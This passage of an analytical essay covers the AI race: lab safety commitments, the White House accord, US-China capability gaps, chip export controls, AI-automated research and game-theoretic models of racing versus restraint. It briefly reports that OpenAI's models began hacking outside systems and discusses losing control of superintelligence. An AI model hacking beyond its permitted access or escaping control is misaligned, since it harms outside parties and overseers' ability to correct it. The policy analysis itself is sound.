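Such clauses assume that once a dangerous model is available with weak safeguards, strong safeguards on a second one protect few people. Williams and colleagues reply that labs struggle to measure even their own models' capabilities, let alone a rival's hidden safeguards. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users. Small relaxations can add up, and one careless lab could lead several others to relax their safeguards at once. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline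 could persuade a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor had killed more people.

The clauses also do little to deter carelessness. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat to speed up again can restrain a rival because a faster competitor reduces its profits. But a lab that only weakens its own safeguards does little harm to the careless rival.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though it adds that this has not yet happened. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that US politics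 had turned towards competitiveness, and that some later safeguards might be impossible for a single company. Semafor quoted one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic's old commitment to pause already had an escape clause, and they had doubted that the company would ever do it. They also say that a lab that must stop at a threshold has an incentive not to notice that it has reached it. They prefer an honest policy to one that a lab won't follow, and they welcome the new reports on the risks of internal models. But many people had thought the commitment was binding, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them. Other labs may now weaken their own policies without offering anything in return.

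Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. (Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had reached its threshold for such progress, because of what it expected from future models.) If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to contain the risk, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can show that theirs are safe, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

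The first promise closely resembles what the leader does in the 2013 model when capabilities are public, which is to take only as much safety precaution as its lead allows. The second is the conditional restraint that can work in a trust dilemma. Neither applies when a close rival is careless, which is the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, but does not promise one.

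OpenAI has slowed some of its development without waiting for its rivals to do the same. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The slowdown followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered.

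A lab can therefore stop for weeks without losing its place, at least when it has just had a scare. But a security failure damages the lab's own reputation and systems, so the lab bears a larger share of the harm than it would in a shared catastrophe. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether a lab would pause for months to protect everyone else. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

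The *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed by late July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues responded in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that some preparation was worthwhile, but they weren't sure the benefits of pacing would outweigh its downsides. If pacing became necessary, they would want danger thresholds set in advance, and they would want labs to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading existing AI. They want any policy to avoid penalising the more cautious labs, and they warn that without better ways to verify what labs are doing, pacing could turn into a pause.

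In September Amodei called on labs to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call, but their support did not commit them to a particular pace.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. In Gan's baseline, slowing every lab enough to delay the end of the takeoff by two or three months would lower the risk from 75% to around 70%. Repeated waits could lower it further if labs didn't make up the lost time between them.

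**The White House Accord.** On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from five labs (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" here refers to AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor and give a board committee oversight of the results. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Anthropic's Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

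Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab can still choose its own research share. If audits persuaded every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving less for their customers, and the risk would fall to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the risk would be 4.1%.

This calculation doesn't account for audits that stop a training run until the lab fixes a problem. The accord calls for companies to fix the problems they find, and OpenAI's August pause shows that doing so can delay research. Audits might therefore slow labs somewhat more than Gan estimates, if the labs act on them.

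### Racing while asking for rules

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the fact that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they may not agree on what Anthropic should do instead. The money at stake makes the charge easy to believe. According to a Reuters report that Basu cites, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

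Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer a partial defence of labs that call for a slowdown while racing. In their model, a firm can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race if the others won't. It may support regulation because a common rule would relieve the pressure to cut back on safety. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but any lab could use the same defence, including one that cared only about profit.

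The labs' stronger argument is that a careful developer does more good at the frontier than outside it. Anthropic says a lab that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research and influence others. There is some evidence for the influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and California, New York and the European Union later drew on such policies for their rules. The same influence could also lead others to follow Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment.

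But a lab that joins the frontier also adds to the race. In Gan's model, going from two labs to three raises the risk by 22 percentage points, so a careful third lab would have to reduce the risk by at least that much to be worth having. A real one might, since Gan assumes that labs are all alike and don't learn from each other's safety research. However, staying at the frontier takes enormous capital. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that investors won't tolerate promises that reduce returns, so even a lab founded for safety faces pressure to behave like any other. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can help under some conditions. Such a project could do safety research at the frontier without needing to satisfy investors.

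David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape rules to keep competitors out. Fist and colleagues also worry about this and want to avoid rules that concentrate power in a few firms. But the economic models imply that a race with fewer labs is safer. A rule that shut out newcomers could therefore both improve safety and enrich the established labs, so a rule is not necessarily bad just because a lab would profit from it.

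Heavy paperwork for every developer would mostly burden small ones, and Anthropic's own policy recommendations include sparing them unnecessary compliance work. Amodei's proposed waits would fall mainly on labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic, so regulatory capture is a less convincing explanation for the waits, though not necessarily for the rest of the plan. Whatever their motives, labs also have a reason to want the government to set the limit, because a private agreement to slow down might violate antitrust law.

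## How large the leads are between labs and between countries

The size of a lead matters because it is the time a leader can spend on safety without being overtaken. Suppose a lab is four months ahead of a rival whose speed doesn't change. The lab can stop for four months, or work at half speed for eight, before the rival draws level. Either way it loses four months of progress, which is its whole lead. Similarly, a law that made every US lab wait would put the country's lead at little risk if its foreign rivals were years behind, and at more risk if they were only weeks behind.

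How long a lab can slow down without losing its lead depends on its nearest rival. A US lab that is seven months ahead of every Chinese lab but one month ahead of another US lab can slow down for only one month, unless a common rule slows the other US lab too.

### Gaps between US labs

The research group Epoch AI combines scores on dozens of tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-point gap corresponds to about six months of progress.

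A lab's position on this measure can change quickly. OpenAI was 5.7 months behind the trend in September 2024 and 1.6 months ahead of it that December, when it released the full version of o1. Google DeepMind went from 7.2 months behind to 0.6 months ahead within May 2024. A lab looks furthest behind just before a release, so comparisons on a single date are a poor guide to underlying strength.

The rankings were just as unstable in 2026. When the Beijing lab Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 in July, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked only models from Anthropic and OpenAI above it. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that by mid-September K3 had dropped to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. This suggests the leading US lab is usually weeks or a few months ahead of the next one, at least in public models.

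### The gap between the United States and China

Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government test centre, estimate China's lag in months. Epoch AI uses its index, and CAISI runs its own set of benchmarks. Other estimates are in percent, including those in Stanford's AI Index, summarised by Caixin Global (2026), and the Bloomberg Intelligence figures in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The two latest estimates are in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, and Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

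| Period | China's lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | CAISI |
| April 2026 | 2.7% | Caixin Global |
| June 2026 | 6%, down from 9% in May | *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* |
| October 2026 | About 3% | China Daily |
| November 2026 | Could reach 9 months | Ahmed |

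The gap between US and Chinese models looks smaller in percentage scores than in months. If a US model answers 93% of questions correctly and a Chinese model 90%, they are only 3 percentage points apart, but the Chinese model makes over 40% more errors. The gap in scores also shrinks as both models approach 100%, even if the weaker model is still as many months behind.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 briefly made the US lead over China look much smaller. US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that put the lead at six to 12 months, according to *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, argued that China had caught up. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12,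 according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

Moonshot chose those benchmarks, and the gap varies by skill. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had already topped a global ranking in agentic coding, where a model works through programming tasks on its own. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and US government testers, found that K3 was significantly below the newest frontier models in cyberattack skills.

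The average lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a better guide than any single release. The strongest of these models are Chinese, and Epoch AI estimates that they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A reasonable range for China's overall lag in public models in late 2026 is therefore four to nine months, with a smaller gap in coding and a larger one in cyber skills.

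The same open-weight models are eight points behind on the index. At the long-run trend of 14 points a year, that would be a lag of nearly seven months rather than four. The frontier has probably been moving faster than the trend, though differences in averaging may explain part of the mismatch.

### What public models leave out

All of these comparisons omit unreleased models. If a US lab keeps its best model internal for three months while a Chinese lab releases immediately, a measured gap of six months is really nine. Chinese labs may also hold models back, which would make the true gap smaller, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

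Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a steady pace of progress with a single jump. Including its recent internal models makes that explanation much less plausible and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. Labs can also run their models with far more compute than customers can afford, so the same model may be more useful inside the lab.

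### What builds a lead and what erodes it

Compute is the largest US advantage. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a ninefold lead equals about 19 months of growth, but China's models are only four to nine months behind. Chinese labs seem to be making up much of the difference by using efficient methods and learning from others. US labs also use a lot of their compute to serve customers, which does little to extend their research lead.

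The compute advantage starts with chip manufacturing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips with machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. ASML can't sell its most advanced machines to China, so Chinese chipmakers have to use older equipment, which is slower and wastes more chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

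The United States has a less certain advantage in talent. China accounts for 41% of top AI papers, according to Stanford's index. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. The United States therefore can't rely on immigration alone to keep the best researchers from working in China.

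Followers can also catch up by distillation, which means collecting a stronger rival model's answers to a large number of questions and training their own model to imitate them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding about 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The US government has made a similar accusation of "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation saves the follower much of the work of discovery, but it needs access to the leader's model, so it works poorly against a model that the leader keeps internal. This gives labs another reason for the kind of secrecy that makes joint slowdowns harder.

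Thieves can also copy unreleased models. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A thief would immediately match the developer on that model but would still need skill and compute to build the next one. Spies also steal designs. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China.

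When a developer publishes a model's weights, every rival can get a copy without stealing it, including rivals with more compute to improve it. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, published the weights of K3, so a Chinese advance can also help US labs.

### Export controls on chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of the equipment used to make them. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800, which kept most of the computing power but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The department blocked these in October 2023, and Nvidia responded with the weaker H20. In December 2024 the department extended the restrictions to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

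The Trump administration has changed its policy on chip exports several times. In April 2025 it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in May it scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip exports to most other countries. By August it had agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese regulators then discouraged firms from buying the chip. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

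A rule issued in January 2026 put the H200 decision into practice. The Commerce Department would consider applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States, and they could ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as they shipped to US customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits. The controls now limited the quality and number of China's chips. In November, Ahmed still named them among the main pressures on Chinese labs, along with a crackdown on distillation.

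There is good evidence that the chip shortage hurts Chinese labs. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese firm overtaking the leading US labs within three to five years at no more than 20%. Lin said US labs could devote huge amounts of compute to research, while his team needed most of its compute just to deliver current products.

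Supporters of chip export controls conclude that selling China more chips would leave the United States less time for alignment. Anthropic, for example, has promised to delay if it is clearly ahead, and a stronger Chinese lab could mean that it no longer is. But a lead over China helps only if US labs use the extra time for safety, and competition among them gives each one a reason not to.

Critics argue that the controls have pushed China towards self-sufficiency. According to DW, Chinese firms responded to the curbs by building dozens of open models on "good enough" technology. The refusal of the H20 also suggests that Beijing values a domestic chip industry above some immediate compute. But the Chinese government wanted self-sufficiency well before 2022. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, aimed to replace foreign chips. The controls probably sped up that effort by giving Huawei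 and others a protected market.

Export controls on chips may also make cooperation harder, because Chinese officials can easily read them as an attempt to keep their country permanently behind. But control over the chip supply gives the United States something to offer in a negotiation, and chips could help each side check that the other is keeping an agreement.

Both arguments about self-sufficiency can be right, because the controls can slow Chinese labs for several years and still leave China with a stronger chip industry afterwards. That is a good result for someone who expects the most dangerous systems to arrive by 2030, provided that labs use the delay to work on safety, but it looks much worse to someone who expects them in 2040.

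### When AI does the research

Automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, could make a lead of a few months far more important. Suppose each lab's pace depends on how good its own best model is, and the follower goes through the same stages as the leader six months later. At 14 points a year, the leader is seven points ahead. If its pace rises to 27 points a year, the same six months put it more than 13 points ahead, and if the pace doubles again, the lead grows to 27 points.

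The leader's advantage in capability grows, but the leader gains no extra time to spend on safety. It has less time to spend on each new capability, because new capabilities arrive faster. The lead in months grows only if something holds the follower back, such as a shortage of compute, and shrinks if the follower can copy or steal the leader's advances.

The best measurement so far of whether this has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an outside evaluator, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would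 not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's public estimate, based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, is that Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

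AI progress can speed up for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's case for automation therefore depends on what it saw inside Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. The company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, which could have shown whether a leading lab was using any of its advantage for safety.

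Even so, outsiders learned more from this assessment than they could have from public models. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall AI progress requires a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, because progress comes from both more training compute and better methods. If the two contribute equally at first and compute growth stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If compute contributes half as much as methods, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

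Finding better methods also takes labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important, and progress is proportional to the square root of their product, then multiplying progress by 2 to 3 with the same compute takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Cotra raises this to around 10 times because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic staff informally estimate a similar 12-fold gain from internal models, but people are poor judges of their own productivity.

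Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a separate calculation with a weaker result, Kwa (2026) infers from this increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's own estimates of how often agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers still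 have to find and repair the failures.

By September, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that heavy users can run up bills of $23,000 a day. At that price, automated research favours labs with plenty of money and chips.

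### What could stop a lead from compounding

Some of a researcher's work may resist automation. If half of it can't be sped up, making the other half instantaneous only doubles output. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent use for this kind of reason. People at the company still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

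The need to run experiments also limits how much AI can speed up research. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that agents can write and debug code in hours, but testing an idea still takes cluster time, power and clean data. In Cotra's simple model, ten times the labour with the same experiment compute yields about three times the progress. Good ideas may also become harder to find, in which case labour would have to keep growing to maintain the faster pace.

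*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. The evidence supports a speed-up at one lab, but it doesn't yet show that each improvement will produce a larger one.

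If compute for experiments is the main limit on research, it should slow China more than the United States. Taken literally, the same model implies that a country with equal labour and a ninth of the compute discovers new methods at a third of the speed. Copying would narrow the difference, as it has so far. Chip controls would therefore matter more when research is automated, especially if US labs stopped releasing their best models.

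### What China is racing for

China's plans are mostly about using AI widely, and they don't resemble a programme to build superintelligence first. The AI+ Initiative, which doesn't mention superintelligence, aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Chinese leaders have called for faster development and technological self-reliance, but also for controlling the risks and creating a global framework for governing AI. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned about political rumours, data leaks and cyberattacks.

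Some firms are more ambitious. Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company was ultimately aiming for superintelligence in the strict sense. Moonshot also aimed for more than "good enough", since its K3 model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was by far the largest open-weight model when it came out. Statements like Liang's and Wu's also attract investors and staff, as they do in the United States, and they aren't evidence of what the government would support.

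Spending is only weak evidence that China is aiming for wide use of AI rather than superintelligence. Stanford's AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, and 50 notable US models against 30 from China, but private investment figures miss much of what the Chinese state spends. A shortage of chips would also lead Chinese firms to choose smaller, cheaper models even if they badly wanted to build superintelligence.

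The Chinese government appears to be pursuing wide use of AI and self-reliance, while a few Chinese firms pursue AGI or more with the chips they can get. That could change quickly if Beijing came to believe a US lab was close to a decisive advantage. The clearest sign would be a decision to pool the country's best chips in one closed project. Such a project could be a serious competitor even though China has less compute than the US, because US compute is spread over several companies. If five companies split the US total equally, each would have less than twice as much as all of China.

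## Whether a state gains more by racing or by pausing

The United States is months ahead of China in AI models and much further ahead in compute. It could use those advantages to reach superintelligence sooner or to take more care on the way. The argument for speed has five premises:

1. Superintelligence is possible and could arrive soon.
2. The first state to build it will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
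3. A rival's victory would be intolerable.
4. The rival will not stop, whatever anyone else does.
5. The risk of losing control of the system is low enough to accept.

The best-known argument for racing is Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner claims there that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

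*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a blunter 2026 version by Hunter Ash. A country under nuclear attack can retaliate with weapons it already has, but Ash argues that a country that loses the race to superintelligence can't build its own in time. Ash also expects a treaty to be nearly impossible to enforce and thinks an agreement would make sense only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%".

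Events since 2024 have strengthened the case for racing. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading labs, which could turn a small lead into a large one. China's public models are only about four to nine months behind, so a one-year US pause would probably end the US lead. Sarah Kreps makes a different argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She argues that faster development could make the world more stable, because the ambiguous period before AGI arrives may be the most dangerous.

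The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. A government might still race at those odds if it thought defeat would be terrible enough, so the decision depends heavily on how bad defeat would be compared with the dangers of racing.

### Would the first state to arrive dominate the others?

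The premise that superintelligence could come soon is now the hardest to dismiss. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of the time until AGI have since become much shorter.

A much stronger claim is that the first state to build advanced AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that this would require a sudden jump in military power and a way to defeat the other side's nuclear deterrent. If the leader's power grew gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene before its lead became decisive.

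Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would let one state dominate another. If AI systems progress through 30 levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The winner would therefore need a large lead, and rivals can shrink a lead by stealing the leader's models or attacking its data centres. The political scientist James Fearon also argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

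Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue in *Engines of Power* (2023) that electricity and other general-purpose technologies changed military power slowly, because economies and armed forces took a long time to learn to use them. A country that is good at spreading a technology can therefore stay competitive without inventing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that military strength still depends on large numbers of weapons, and that robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

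This argument works well for AI that people have to fit into existing factories and armies. It is weaker for a superintelligence that could win through cyberattacks without building anything, or that, unlike past technologies, could do much of the fitting itself.

Supporters of racing can also reply that self-improving AI might give a state a large lead within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would be the hardest to control. A state that loses control of its superintelligence has no strategic advantage, however large its lead.

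### What fear of defeat can justify

Many supporters of racing fear that an authoritarian state with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable but warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. Even someone who considers a Chinese victory far worse than an American one still has to compare that outcome with catastrophe.

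*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes this comparison with a simple model. If nobody builds superintelligence, both states get 0. A state that builds it alone gains W if it succeeds and loses D if the result is a catastrophe, so building alone is worse than joint restraint when the chance of catastrophe is above

W / (W + D).

The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. How bad defeat would be doesn't affect the threshold, because a state that trusts its rival to hold back has no defeat to fear.

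Defeat matters when a state doubts its rival. Let victory be worth 1 and catastrophe −20, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence. If both states race, each is equally likely to get there first. The earlier formula for the trust dilemma then shows how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back:

| Payoff from defeat | Confidence needed before holding back |
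|---|---|
| −1 | 28% |
| −5 | 54% |
| −20 | 81% |

In this example, fear of defeat makes verification more valuable, but it never makes racing the better choice against a rival that will certainly hold back.

The size of W is disputable. One reader of the essay objected that, to someone who cares about what humanity could do with the resources of space, victory could be as good as catastrophe would be bad. A leader might also hope that superintelligence would extend their own life. If W and D are equal, the threshold is 50%, which is close to Ash's view.

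Evidence can partly settle whether the rival would hold back. China's published plans don't describe a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing could lead a rival to race too by convincing it that restraint is hopeless.

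Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs don't quite support restraint. After they discount the benefits of winning, a state gets 3 if neither side races, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so the slightest doubt that the rival will hold back favours racing. The case for restraint needs something more, such as extra benefits from cooperation or a risk of extinction that is worse than defeat, and they raise both possibilities.

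### Why racing may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept that winning the race would give a state a decisive advantage, but argue that this is a reason not to race. They describe three dangers for the side that expects to win.

The first danger is war. A state that expects its rival to gain the power to disarm it has a strong reason to attack before that happens. Katzke and Futerman see three ways a US project could avoid provoking an attack:

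- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress, but a project that needs huge data centres is hard to hide.
- China might think it could win, but then the race would be close, and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

Theft creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal American models, racing won't give the United States a lasting lead. If China can't steal them, it has more reason to use force.

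The second danger is loss of control. A state would gain a decisive advantage over rivals with AI of their own only if progress were very fast, which would leave little time to find out whether control methods still work. The third danger is that a US victory could end American democracy, because the few people who controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

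Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might still decide to race. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so racing looks better. But the example leaves out war. If racing also brought an 11% chance of a war as bad as either outcome, the total risk would be about 20% either way. Even without the risk of war, an agreement that cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10% would make restraint the better choice.

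They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. In their illustrative game, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a two-sided race 1 and holding back alone 0. A state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do so. That threshold is low because the game assumes racing alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, the threshold would be 50%. The three dangers are reasons to think joint restraint is better than winning alone, but they don't show how much better.

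Rendall and colleagues doubt that war is as likely as this argument implies. Policymakers who see superintelligence as science fiction won't start a war to prevent it, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that seems harmless. The researchers think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, noting that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Preventive war is therefore more likely late in a race, once governments take superintelligence seriously.

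A reader of Katzke and Futerman also objected that joint restraint may be best for both countries' citizens while racing alone is best for the state as an actor. The clearest example is the concentration of power, which citizens would see as a harm but the officials who expect to hold that power might see as a benefit.

The argument that racing is self-defeating also applies only to people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage. Someone who expects a large but limited advantage can deny that a rival would go to war over it. But they also have less to fear from coming second, so they have less reason to risk losing control of the technology.

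Aschenbrenner proposed addressing the control problem by building a lead and using part of it to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China neither attacks nor catches up, and then either accepts an American safety regime or can be disarmed with tolerable harm. The US government would also have to use the lead for safety, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

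### A small model of the choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces the dispute to one inequality. Two countries each choose careful or accelerated development, and exactly one of them builds AGI first. The first gets A and the second gets B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful one's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, each loses K, the expected harm from accidents, misuse and conflict.

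The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > K.

The left side is the expected gain from accelerating while the other country is careful. If K is larger than this gain, the game is a trust dilemma.

With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2, a country gains 1.8 from accelerating alone, before subtracting K. Each country gets 7 when both are careful. If K is 1, accelerating alone brings 7.8, so each country accelerates. If K is 3, it brings only 5.8, so neither country has reason to accelerate while the other is careful.

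Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In one version, both are careful until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If careful and fast development earn the same in the meantime, their formula for stable cooperation simplifies to

K > a(0.5 − x)(A − B),

where a is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With K at 1, countries that would race in a single round can cooperate as long as a is below about 56%. The prospect of many more rounds gives each country something to lose by cheating. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain before AGI seems imminent, provided that each side can detect acceleration within a round.

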